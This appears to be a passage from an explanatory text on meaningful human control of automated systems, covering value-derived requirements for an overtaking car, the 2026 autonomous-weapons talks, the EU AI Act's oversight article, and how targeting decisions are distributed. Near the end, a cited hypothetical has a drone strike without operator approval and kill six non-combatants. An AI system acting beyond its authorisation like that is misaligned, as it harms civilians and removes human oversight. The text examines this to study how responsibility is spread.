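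- Pulling on the wheel is a means to correcting the drift.
- The gap of 1.5 metres is a goal, and achieving it contributes to protecting the rider.
- The spare half second enables the driver to keep the gap but does not keep it, because the driver still has to steer.
- The handover torque of 3 newton metres removes an obstacle, a wheel too stiff to turn in time.

Writing down which relation holds shows how much each element achieves. For example, a driver's ability to correct the steering only enables safe passing, so counting it as protection in its own right would be a mistake.

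Designers can also work upwards from an existing feature. If they ask what the torque of 3 newton metres is for, the engineers may answer that it lets the driver take over, but also that it stops a stray elbow from switching the automation off. The second answer would reveal another value, the driver's convenience, which nobody had written down and which favours a stiffer wheel.

### Whose reasons count

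Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so designers have to decide which reasons and people are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place the candidates on their scale from proximal to distal by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the action, and distal reasons take effect through them. Only their order on the scale matters, so somebody on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater still has a proximal reason, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

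The scale also helps to identify who holds which reasons. Drivers typically hold the more proximal reasons, while governments express distal ones through laws. But one person can hold reasons at several distances. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, to have an early night and ultimately to do well at work.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot, which the driver had to supervise, when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car did track the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also had a distal reason, to arrive safely, which the car failed to track in two ways. It did not detect the lorry, and earlier it had not slowed down and pulled over when he did not react to repeated warnings.

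They conclude that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful control. Better automation can increase control if it makes the system more responsive to people's reasons. The invented car has much the same weakness as the Tesla. The driver can override it by pulling on the wheel, but it does not act on the driver's wish to avoid hitting anyone.

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that intentions and plans are the wrong things to track, because they belong with motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires that move a person to act. A normative reason, by contrast, is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the person knows it. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason but no normative reason.

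Veluwenkamp's argument starts from the theory of responsibility behind the tracking condition. People with an irresistible addiction act on motivating reasons all the time, but they lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons they have to stop. If the tracking condition gets its plausibility from this theory, he argues, it must concern normative reasons as well. He keeps the scale from proximal to distal reasons, since it applies to both kinds.

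The overtaking case supports him. Until the driver notices the motorcyclist, the car perfectly tracks the driver's intention to let it carry on, even though it is on course to come within 0.6 metres of the motorcyclist. A defender of motivating reasons could reply that the driver also has a more distal intention not to hit anybody. But a driver who cared nothing for motorcyclists would lack that intention, and the car should still keep clear of them.

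A drawback of this view is that a sensor can measure a pull on the wheel but not what a driver ought to do. Somebody has to decide beforehand which facts count as reasons, and a manufacturer could abuse this power by overriding drivers whenever it thinks it knows better. This is a good reason to write the decision into a hierarchy, where other people can challenge it.

Veluwenkamp also finds a problem for anyone who uses tracking to assign responsibility. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, whatever is a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The rider's safety would then be a reason for the driver, the engineer and the regulator, and the fact that a car tracked it would not show which of them was responsible. He considers three responses: rejecting these theories, going back to motivating reasons, or leaving responsibility to the tracing condition alone.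 He finds the last most plausible.

Baum and colleagues reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. A research leader, for instance, has reasons to make time for students because she supervises them. This ties reasons to particular people again, though Baum and colleagues concede that it does so only where somebody holds a suitable role. The dispute matters less for deriving requirements than for assigning blame. On either view, the car should respond to the rider's presence even if the driver has not noticed it.

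### When reasons conflict

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate a way of ranking reasons that uses two rules. A system responds to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and it responds to the most proximal reason that passes this test. In one story, Lucy is driving home through thick fog. Her car swerves around a wreck she has not seen, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. In another, John wants to drive past the same accident without stopping. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because society's duty of rescue outranks his plan to go home.

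They offer these rules only as an example of a policy that puts safety before individual freedom, and they accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. The rules are flawed because a more distal reason is not always weightier. Suppose a driver swerves across a solid line to avoid a motorcyclist. The intention to swerve conflicts with a traffic regulation, which is more distal, so a car that applied the rules literally would block the swerve. Yet Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, give this kind of swerve as an example of acceptable rule-breaking.

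Ranking is also useless without detection. Lucy's car can protect her because it has recognised the wreck, but the invented car cannot give priority to a rider it has not detected. The requirement about the driver's spare time is needed for this situation.

Manufacturers should not settle all such conflicts themselves. Mecacci and colleagues discuss a proposal to make automated cars imitate human drivers, which could include speeding where most people do. Other road users might find these cars easier to predict, but engineers would then decide which traffic laws to disregard. That decision belongs to legislators, who answer to voters.

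Suppose the driver of the invented car wants to overtake quickly, its maker wants to avoid interruptions that annoy customers, and society wants riders to be safe. Van de Poel describes four general strategies for handling such conflicts between values.

The designers could score each possible design on every value and choose the one with the highest weighted total, but the result then depends on the weights. In an example from van de Poel's lecture, three designs score 17, 15 and 16 points when privacy has a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2. With equal weights, the third design has the highest total.

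They could instead set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. But someone has to justify the minimums, and there may be no design that meets them, or several.

Specifying a value differently sometimes removes a conflict. If convenience means an effortless journey rather than a fast one, the driver loses little when the car waits behind the motorcycle. But people can relax a value too far, for example by shrinking the gap that counts as safe until every design passes.

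Finally, the designers could look for an invention that removes the conflict, such as a second sensor that detects the motorcycles the first one misses, though such an invention may not exist.

For the overtaking car, it seems right to start with a minimum gap. The rider gains nothing from the driver's faster journey and never agreed to the risk, so the driver and the maker should not be able to reduce that gap for convenience. They can still negotiate over designs that keep it. Umbrello (2021) makes a similar distinction in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, between values a design should promote and values it should respect.

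Stakeholders may also disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, or how to define or specify it. They do not always have to resolve these disagreements to agree on a requirement. A maker might accept the margin of 0.5 seconds because it fears lawsuits, while a motorcyclists' association might accept it because it wants to save lives. But van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect everyone else's.

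### Four properties of a system under control

A team could carefully derive requirements from the protection of road users and still omit something that human control needs. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that help connect the tracking and tracing conditions with engineering. The table lists each property with a requirement that might follow from it for the invented car.

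| Property | What it involves | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | People define the conditions in which the system may morally be used, and it stays within them | No automated overtaking on roads where drivers cannot correct a drift in time |
| Compatible representations | Person and machine have a suitable picture of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | The driver can see which road users the car has detected |
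| Ability and authority | Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability | The driver can correct a drift towards another road user with at least 0.5 seconds to spare |
| Links to responsible people | People know their responsibility when they make morally significant decisions, and others can trace outcomes back to those decisions | A record shows who permitted automated overtaking and why |

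Car engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated system can function, such as certain roads and weather. The moral version adds the conditions in which it ought to function. A person can use a hammer as a weapon, but in most cases ought not to. Similarly, the invented car can overtake on a two-way road, but that doesn't mean anyone should let it while it sometimes fails to detect motorcycles.

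Engineers can keep a machine inside physical limits with geofencing, which confines it to an area, or flight envelope protection, which prevents a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot always put numbers on them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people, not machines, to decide when a system should go outside its moral domain. They also want people to be free to conclude that AI is unacceptable in some settings.

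Representations matter because each party may believe that the other is in charge. If the invented car displayed the road users it had detected, a driver who compared the screen with the road might notice that the motorcycle was missing. Without that comparison, the driver would have no sign of the failure.

The property of ability and authority applies most directly to the driver. The law makes the driver responsible, and the handover torque gives the driver authority over the steering. But a driver who has too little time to react lacks the ability to use that authority and is likely to become a scapegoat.

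The links to responsible people run in both directions. The manager who permits automated overtaking should know at the time that they share responsibility for the results. After an accident, investigators should be able to trace it back to that decision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition, but they consider it necessary for checking whether that condition is met.

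The properties came from structured brainstorming among engineers, computer scientists, designers, philosophers and an ethnographer, not from an experiment. The team considers all four necessary but does not claim that together they are sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on context. The properties therefore work better as a checklist for finding missing requirements than as a source of figures such as 0.5 seconds, which designers still have to justify for each system.

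### How a derivation goes wrong

Some derivations fail at the top level because nobody has defined the value. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of trust, which leads to very different requirements depending on whether it means reliability or benevolence. "Safety" is equally ambiguous in the overtaking case. One engineer might pursue it by making the car brake more gently for its passengers, and another by making it leave more room for riders, but only the second design would benefit the motorcyclist.

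In other derivations, the value is lost when designers replace it with something easier to measure. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss robots that lift hospital patients out of bed. Engineers can specify a safe angle and speed for the lift. But being lifted by a human carer also helps to build a relationship in which patients are honest about their symptoms and take their medicine. A robot could meet every requirement for the movement and still leave patients worse off.

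Van de Poel similarly objects that statistical measures of fairness ignore matters such as whether people went through a fair procedure. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) criticises an approach in which designers translate values into requirements that a computer can check automatically. Because the approach concentrates on measurable requirements, it is limited to technical compliance, although an AI system also includes people and organisations.

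A carmaker might check supervision with a sensor that detects hands on the wheel, but drivers can hold the wheel while looking at a phone, so the sensor measures touch, not attention. The 0.5-second margin is also a substitute, since test drivers who know the car is about to fail may achieve it easily, while ordinary drivers on a familiar road may not. Designers can guard against this by repeating van de Poel's test of adequacy for each measure and asking whether a rider could still be in danger when the result is satisfactory.

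Leaving out stakeholders is harder to spot, because the people who would object are absent. Designers who interview only car owners will probably hear a lot about comfort and journey times. A motorcyclist could tell them that riders swerve around potholes, so a 1.5-metre gap can close even if the car does not drift. People who are in the room may also fall silent, and Aizenberg and van den Hoven advise designers to treat silence as a cue to pause and check that everyone still has a voice.

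Designers could easily overlook another stakeholder in the invented case, the oncoming driver. On a two-way road, a driver who steers away from the motorcycle may steer towards oncoming traffic. If the designers have considered only the rider, a test could record a successful correction just as the car enters another vehicle's path. The requirement refers to "another road user" rather than "the motorcyclist", so it also covers the oncoming driver, but only if the designers measure the gap on both sides of the car.

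## Working out what the law requires at each level

The designers of the overtaking car can trade convenience against other values, but they must obey the law. An analyst therefore has to add legal duties to the requirements derived from values. Few legal rules cover all four levels. To find out which levels a rule covers, the analyst asks whom it binds, what they have to do and which observable would show that they had done it. A rule covers a level only if it specifies an observable there.

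Suppose a law requires that a driver be able to override the automation at any moment. The handover torque of 3 newton metres satisfies this law at the design level. But the law sets no requirement at the organisation level, because nobody has to train the driver, or at the interaction level, because nobody has to make sure that the driver can notice a motorcyclist. A manufacturer could comply fully and still sell a car that passes within 0.6 metres of a rider. A missing requirement is not always a fault, since another law may supply it, but the analyst has to check.

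### The weapons talks of 2026

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and take precautions. These duties belong mostly to the value level because they set requirements for attacks but do not specify how to build or supervise a weapon that selects its own targets.

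For more than ten years, states have discussed adding such rules to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. The legal news service JURIST reports that the states instead gave a group of government experts until 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

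Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Because the CCW decides by consensus, either country could block the majority.

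Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way during the last night. A proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and by two in the morning the text was only a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and deleted "prohibitions and restrictions". The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted it. The talks will continue, but they have so far created no new duty at any level.

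### What the draft text asks for

The experts can build on the set of elements that the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), shows how the group tried to turn "context-appropriate human judgement and control" into measures. The table sorts the main measures by level.

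| Level | Measures in the December 2025 draft | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Compliance with humanitarian law; responsibility stays with states and people | What counts as excessive harm in a given attack |
| Organisation | Limits on types of target, area, duration and number of engagements; a responsible chain of command; legal assessment by a human; training | How tight the limits must be |
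| Design | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention; timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism; understandable interfaces; realistic testing | How well a weapon must perform in tests |
| Interaction | No separate measure | Who watches the weapon, what they can see and how quickly they can stop it |

The draft's requirements are fullest at the organisation level. Limits on area and duration can give planners real control, since they can predict far more about a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes than about one that roams a city all day. The requirement for an ability to intervene is weaker than it looks, because it can be met by either timely deactivation or a mechanism such as self-destruction. A weapon that destroyed itself after an hour could therefore comply even if nobody could stop it sooner.

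States disagree about whether the interaction level needs a duty of its own. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether humanitarian law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. On the day the group adopted the text, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia told a meeting the following week that states should choose the forms of control themselves, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

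The group's December draft restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", but its July 2026 draft dropped the restriction. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restore a limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An ordinary bus becomes a military target while it carries soldiers, but it may be civilian again by the time a weapon strikes it. A tank's status is much less likely to change. The restriction would therefore let planners decide in advance whether a target is military, which somebody would otherwise have to judge at the moment of attack.

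The July draft still required weapons to select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats had wording of this kind deleted during the last 15 hours of the September talks. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) attributes the same report to the *Washington Post* and adds that the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. If the report is right, the negotiators removed a duty that could have supplied a legal requirement at the interaction level. Austria complained more generally that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone.

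### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that American officials avoid the word "control" because it might imply that a weapon needs constant human input. An American delegation argued that operators who reflexively approve every strike a weapon recommends have control but exercise little judgement. It also argued that automation can sometimes put human judgement into effect. Article 36 had used a similar example, of a person pressing a button, to argue for stronger human control.

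Much of the directive concerns the design level. Developers must verify and test weapons in realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand the interface and switch functions on and off. At the organisation level, the directive requires training and doctrine. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming objects.

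The directive applies at the interaction level mainly when something goes wrong. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request further operator input. Firlej and Taeihagh treat this as direct control within a policy that otherwise relies on control by design.

This safeguard depends on the weapon detecting its own failure. If the weapon misclassified an ambulance as a military lorry with high confidence, nothing would trigger a request for human input, as in the invented car's silent failure. The directive also does not require a person to approve every target, and it leaves "appropriate" undefined.

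### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For civil systems, the most developed general rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. Oversight can consist of either or both of these kinds of measure:

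- The provider builds measures into the system before it goes on the market, where this is technically feasible. These belong to the design level.
- The provider identifies other measures in advance, and the deployer carries them out. These belong to the organisation level.

For hiring software, the provider might build in a display of the factors behind each score and a way to reverse a rejection. It might also specify that a trained recruiter should review rejections, and the employer would then have to arrange this. Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

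Article 14 also sets some requirements at the interaction level. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

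But people who are enabled to detect an anomaly may still miss it. Article 14 does not specify how quickly overseers must react or what share of them must succeed. A recruiter could have a clear display, good training and the authority to reverse any rejection, but only ten seconds for each applicant. The duty to provide "necessary support" may well include giving overseers enough time, though a court or regulator would have to decide how much is enough.

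The Act originally scheduled these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 14 also does not apply directly to ordinary cars, which have their own approval rules, although the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules. Article 14 is therefore a useful model for the overtaking car, but not a legal duty. A stop function also has to suit the task, because a car that halted beside a motorcyclist on a two-way road would endanger the oncoming driver.

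### Rules that depend on the situation

None of these texts states exactly how much control a particular weapon needs. Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single formula could. A Dutch proposal placed meaningful control in the planning of an attack, which would leave a weapon unrestrained if civilians arrived later. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, because it would prohibit systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and shells.

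The analysis starts from three roles that humans must keep. As a fail-safe, a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage. For accountability, humans must be involved enough that somebody can be held criminally responsible if the weapon's actions break the law. As moral agents, humans, not machines, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

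How far a weapon may act alone depends on "bridge rules", which take the form "if these conditions hold, then this amount of control is required". Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt five levels of autonomy from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- **L1:** A person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** Software suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
- **L3:** Software selects a target, but cannot attack until a person approves.
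- **L4:** Software selects and attacks targets under the supervision of a person who can override it.
- **L5:** Software selects and attacks targets to achieve goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

The conditions concern what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. "What" covers whether the mission is defensive, whether planners chose the target in advance, and whether the target might contain people. "Where" covers how predictable the surroundings are and whether civilians or hostile machines may be present. "How" covers the weapon's sensors and abilities such as learning, coordinating in a swarm or loitering (circling in search of a target).

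The default is L1 or L2 unless states have agreed on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that L3 might suffice for a target that planners chose in advance, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It might also suffice against human targets in a fully structured setting without civilians. They would allow L4 only for weapons that defend against objects. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm counts in favour of L1 or L2.

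Some gun systems, such as Germany's MANTIS, protect military bases from incoming shells. Under the relevant rule, L4 is enough for a purely defensive weapon that targets only objects, if its setting is sufficiently structured. A shell has no crew, so the "what" condition holds. The "where" condition plausibly holds too if the army has closed the airspace to civilian aircraft. If the system does not learn during use or roam in search of targets, how it works gives no reason for stricter control. The army may therefore let it fire under the supervision of someone who can override it.

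If civilian flights resume, the "where" condition no longer holds and the default applies again. A person would then have to choose every target, possibly in less time than a shell takes to land. To keep using L4, the army would have to close the airspace again or persuade other states to accept a new exception. Under the default, uncertainty about civilians leads to more human control, even when that makes the defence less effective.

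A weakness of the exception is that the speed of incoming shells, which is the main reason for letting the system fire without approval, may also leave the supervisor no time to override it. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise that supervising very fast decisions can create only an illusion of control, and that automation bias is worse when a person's sole task is to override. They therefore require training and interfaces that explain what the machine is about to do. When a shell is seconds away, even a good explanation may come too late, and the closed airspace would protect civilians better than the supervisor could.

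By Amoroso and Tamburrini's standard, the December draft from Geneva allows too much autonomy, because a weapon could comply with the draft's limits on area and duration and still operate at L5. They accept this only if the limits are so narrow that one can reliably trace the choice of target to a person. They would count a salvo fired at a specific line of enemy tanks as L1, because a person has already chosen the tanks. They hesitate over the British Brimstone missile, which could search a designated area and find its own target. In 2007, the Royal Air Force sought a version that let people select the target, because the original did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

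In den Bosch drew a similar line on 4 September when he explained the definition of an autonomous weapon. He distinguished between cases where the people responsible for an attack have identified a particular formation and cases where the system determines what to engage within a category of targets, which fall within the definition. An analyst can use the same test to tell whether the target is chosen at the organisation level or in the running of the machine.

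### Detailed rules or general standards?

General standards adapt better to new circumstances. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that policymakers keep policies broad so that they survive political and market changes, and leave technical matters to specialised agencies. Their comparison of two American departments also shows how much the right kind of control can vary. The Department of Defense insisted on human judgement over weapons, while the Department of Transportation issued guidance that no longer assumed a human driver. Requiring a person at the controls of every autonomous system might make some cars more dangerous. General wording also makes agreement easier, which matters in the CCW because everyone has to agree.

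Vague wording lets states agree without settling what they must do. Words such as "timely" and "context-appropriate" don't describe anything an analyst can observe and check. The ICRC therefore wants to keep the details in the Geneva text and add prohibitions, including one on autonomous weapons that target people, so that the text does more than restate existing law. Austria warns that many separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly note that the 2012 American directive let senior officials override its limits. A weapon that fails a national review today could pass next year if the government changes its policy.

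Their own proposal is still vague, because somebody has to decide when a setting is "sufficiently structured". It also depends on states agreeing to the default and then to each exception. Such agreement seems unlikely within the CCW after the November conference, at which Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". But a government could still adopt the rules for its own forces, and an analyst can use them to assess a weapon even if no state has adopted them.

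The law should probably be more detailed at some levels than at others. Humanitarian law's general duties suit the value level, where no list could anticipate every attack. The law can be more specific at the organisation and design levels, because an inspector can check a permitted area, a training record or a deactivation mechanism. At the interaction level, the law could state the result people must be able to achieve and leave the figures to technical standards. For the overtaking car, the law might require that ordinary drivers be able to correct a drift in time, and a technical standard might set the 0.5-second margin and the conditions for testing it. Engineers could then revise the figure without amending the law, but until somebody wrote the standard, each manufacturer could choose its own margin.

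## Mapping who decides what in the organisation

A legal duty has little effect until somebody carries it out, so at the organisation level the analyst maps the decisions behind what a system did or might do. The map shows who made each decision, what that person knew and what they could still change.

The easiest way to make the map is to start from an event and work backwards. This helps the analyst find the decisions that affected the event, whereas an organisation chart lists the people who are supposed to decide. In the overtaking case, the car is about to pass within 0.6 metres of a motorcyclist, and the driver can still steer away. Earlier, the driver let the car overtake by itself. Before that, somebody decided that a written warning would prepare drivers for silent failures, a manager permitted overtaking under automation, and an official approved the car. The analyst then works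 forwards from the event to find out who will hear about it and whether they can change the car or the rules.

People who decide long before the event usually have more time and options than those who decide during it, but they have to guess what the situation will be. Still, people who decide during the event do not always know more. In the air strike from Ekelhof's research, the pilot knows less than the planners.

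### An air strike, decision by decision

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar then at VU University Amsterdam, studied military targeting by attending courses and exercises and talking to more than 50 practitioners. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog, she describes a strike in which an F-16 carries GPS-guided bombs towards a military compound that planners chose in advance.

Most of the important decisions come before the flight. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Ekelhof follows them through NATO's procedure. The North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, decides to intervene and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences. A joint force commander turns the council's aims into military tasks. Staff then study how the enemy's forces and facilities depend on each other, which can take months, and propose particular targets. They check that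 the intelligence about each target is correct, and that attacking it would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. A board that includes legal and political advisers discusses the proposals, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one. Specialists match weapons to the approved targets and estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander assigns each target to a unit.

Until then, the commander can drop a target, wait for better intelligence or restrict the attack. But the information may already be out of date. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that is a command centre one week but has local people moving back in the next.

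The pilot's briefing has six parts:

- a description of the compound, with everything the planners know about it
- its coordinates
- an estimate of collateral damage, which is low as long as the attackers take certain precautions
- a recommendation of weapons, in this case the GPS-guided bombs
- the desired point of impact
- the weather forecast, which is for a cloudy night with heavy rain.

The pilot can study this package but has gathered none of the intelligence in it. The mission then has six steps:

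1. Find: The planners have already chosen the place, so the pilot only has to fly to an area from which the bombs can reach it. The pilot knows where the aircraft is and can change its course, but does not search for anything.
2. Fix: This step confirms that the target is the right one. Because of the cloud and rain, the pilot typically cannot do so by eye, and relies on the aircraft's systems and the planners' earlier checks. If the planners chose the wrong building, the pilot is unlikely to find out.
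3. Track: Crews track a target to keep their information about it up to date. A compound does not move, so the pilot just flies on. People near it may move, but the pilot cannot see them.
4. Target: This step deals with the law, collateral damage and the risk to friendly forces. Lawyers, intelligence staff and the commander settled these matters before take-off. The pilot enters the coordinates and the angle and speed of impact, and may have permission to strike without asking again, because the expected collateral damage is low.
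5. Engage: The computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot can still refuse to press it, but has learned almost nothing during the flight that would be a reason to refuse. Once released, the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates.
6. Assess: The pilot may be able to report that the bombs hit, but not what damage they did, so other people have to collect more evidence. Their findings can change the commander's next plan but not this strike.

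The strike cannot happen unless the pilot presses the switch, yet the pilot contributes very little judgement to it. Ekelhof says that pressing a switch when a computer suggests it hardly seems an informed decision. But she also says that the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target, and that a good briefing may contain enough information to make the act lawful. She does not choose between these arguments. She considers the pilot's role small but not negligible, and thinks it is better to ask how the military organisation controls its critical decisions.

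Her main reason is that the strike has no single decisive moment. Several people use their discretion at different times, and staff may choose and approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use. A rule about the relationship between a weapon and its operator would not cover that choice. Ekelhof therefore prefers to speak of "distributed control", an idea Umbrello later took up for his operational level.

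The argument is convincing for this strike, but it depends on the months of planning. In dynamic targeting, a target appears unexpectedly, and the pilot may receive too little information to know even what kind of target it is. Forces defending themselves against incoming missiles do not go through an elaborate targeting process. An analyst therefore needs a separate map for each kind of use, because a careful procedure for planned strikes may not cover urgent ones.

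### The nine-block framework

Ekelhof concentrates on what leads up to a strike. The three-layer framework of Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum gives equal space to what follows. With three periods for each layer, it has nine blocks. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, fills them with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use:

| Layer | Before | During | After |
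|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A mission mandate from the United Nations or NATO | The targeting process | A review that informs parliament, sometimes with a second one five years later |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, command relationships and an assigned area | A forward air controller, who can exercise different degrees of control over the release of a weapon | A report on each use of a weapon, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor |
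| Technical | A weapon control status, which sets the level of control over the weapon | Guidance after launch for some missiles, but none for most weapons | An assessment of the damage |

The blocks depend on each other. Before a mission, the mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which determine the possible settings for the weapon. Afterwards, damage assessments go into the reports, which should inform the review. But the review often has no effect on the next mandate. Verdiesen suggests that this is because the Dutch government carries out the review, while the United Nations or NATO writes the mandate.

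She finds two gaps for autonomous weapons, both in the middle column. People still set the weapon's goal, but the weapon chooses the means. If it is fully autonomous, nobody controls the actions it takes to reach the goal, which leaves a gap in the socio-technical layer. The other gap is in the governance layer, where no independent institution monitors the weapon while it operates.

The governance gap largely predates autonomous weapons. The targeting process fills that block for conventional weapons, but the military runs the process itself, and military courts deal with violations only afterwards. Most of the process also takes place before anyone releases a weapon, so it only loosely counts as oversight during use. Autonomy makes the gap more serious because there may no longer be an operator to notice when something goes wrong.

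Tight limits on area and duration may provide enough control without anyone directing the weapon's actions, so the socio-technical gap is not always a fault. An empty block is a reason to check whether the other blocks make up for it.

Verdiesen proposes to address both gaps by monitoring a system's observable inputs and outputs and checking them against concrete rules. This could detect, for example, that a drone had left its permitted area, but somebody would still need the authority and time to respond. She developed the framework with feedback from academic, military and industry experts, and accepts that it still needs validation by a structured scientific method.

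### Does distributed control dilute responsibility?

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for it. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, discusses this "many hands problem" in the Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*. In her scenario, a drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires without an answer and kills six non-combatants.

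An investigator who looked only at the operator might conclude that nobody was responsible, or might unfairly blame someone who had only seconds to think. Trabucco also asks about the developers and the campaign planner who authorised the drone to strike in remote areas. Somebody must also have decided to let the drone fire when nobody replied, or failed to prevent it. These people had far more time than the operator and could have taken advice.

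The best argument for distributed control is that it directs attention to people who were able to make a considered choice. In the air strike, a commander approved the compound as a target, and somebody with authority let the pilot attack without seeing it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further in *Meaningful Human Command*, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, similarly argues that people can retain control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will.

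But even if we know who made each decision in a chain, there may be no one who meets the tracing condition. Suppose that a bus full of civilians stops at the compound an hour before the air strike. The lawyers assessed the target and the specialists estimated civilian harm using the same evidence, which was from before the bus arrived, and the pilot cannot see the bus. Each of them can truthfully say that they relied on the others. They all did their jobs properly, but nobody's job included checking whether civilians had since arrived.

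Software can make it even harder to piece together who decides what. By 2018, American analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the video from their military's drones, and the Department of Defense had started Project Maven to automate some of the work. Ekelhof warns that software which selects the images an analyst sees, or labels someone a combatant, can influence the choice of targets as much as automation in the weapon itself. An organisation could therefore require a person to press the release switch and still leave much of the target selection to software.

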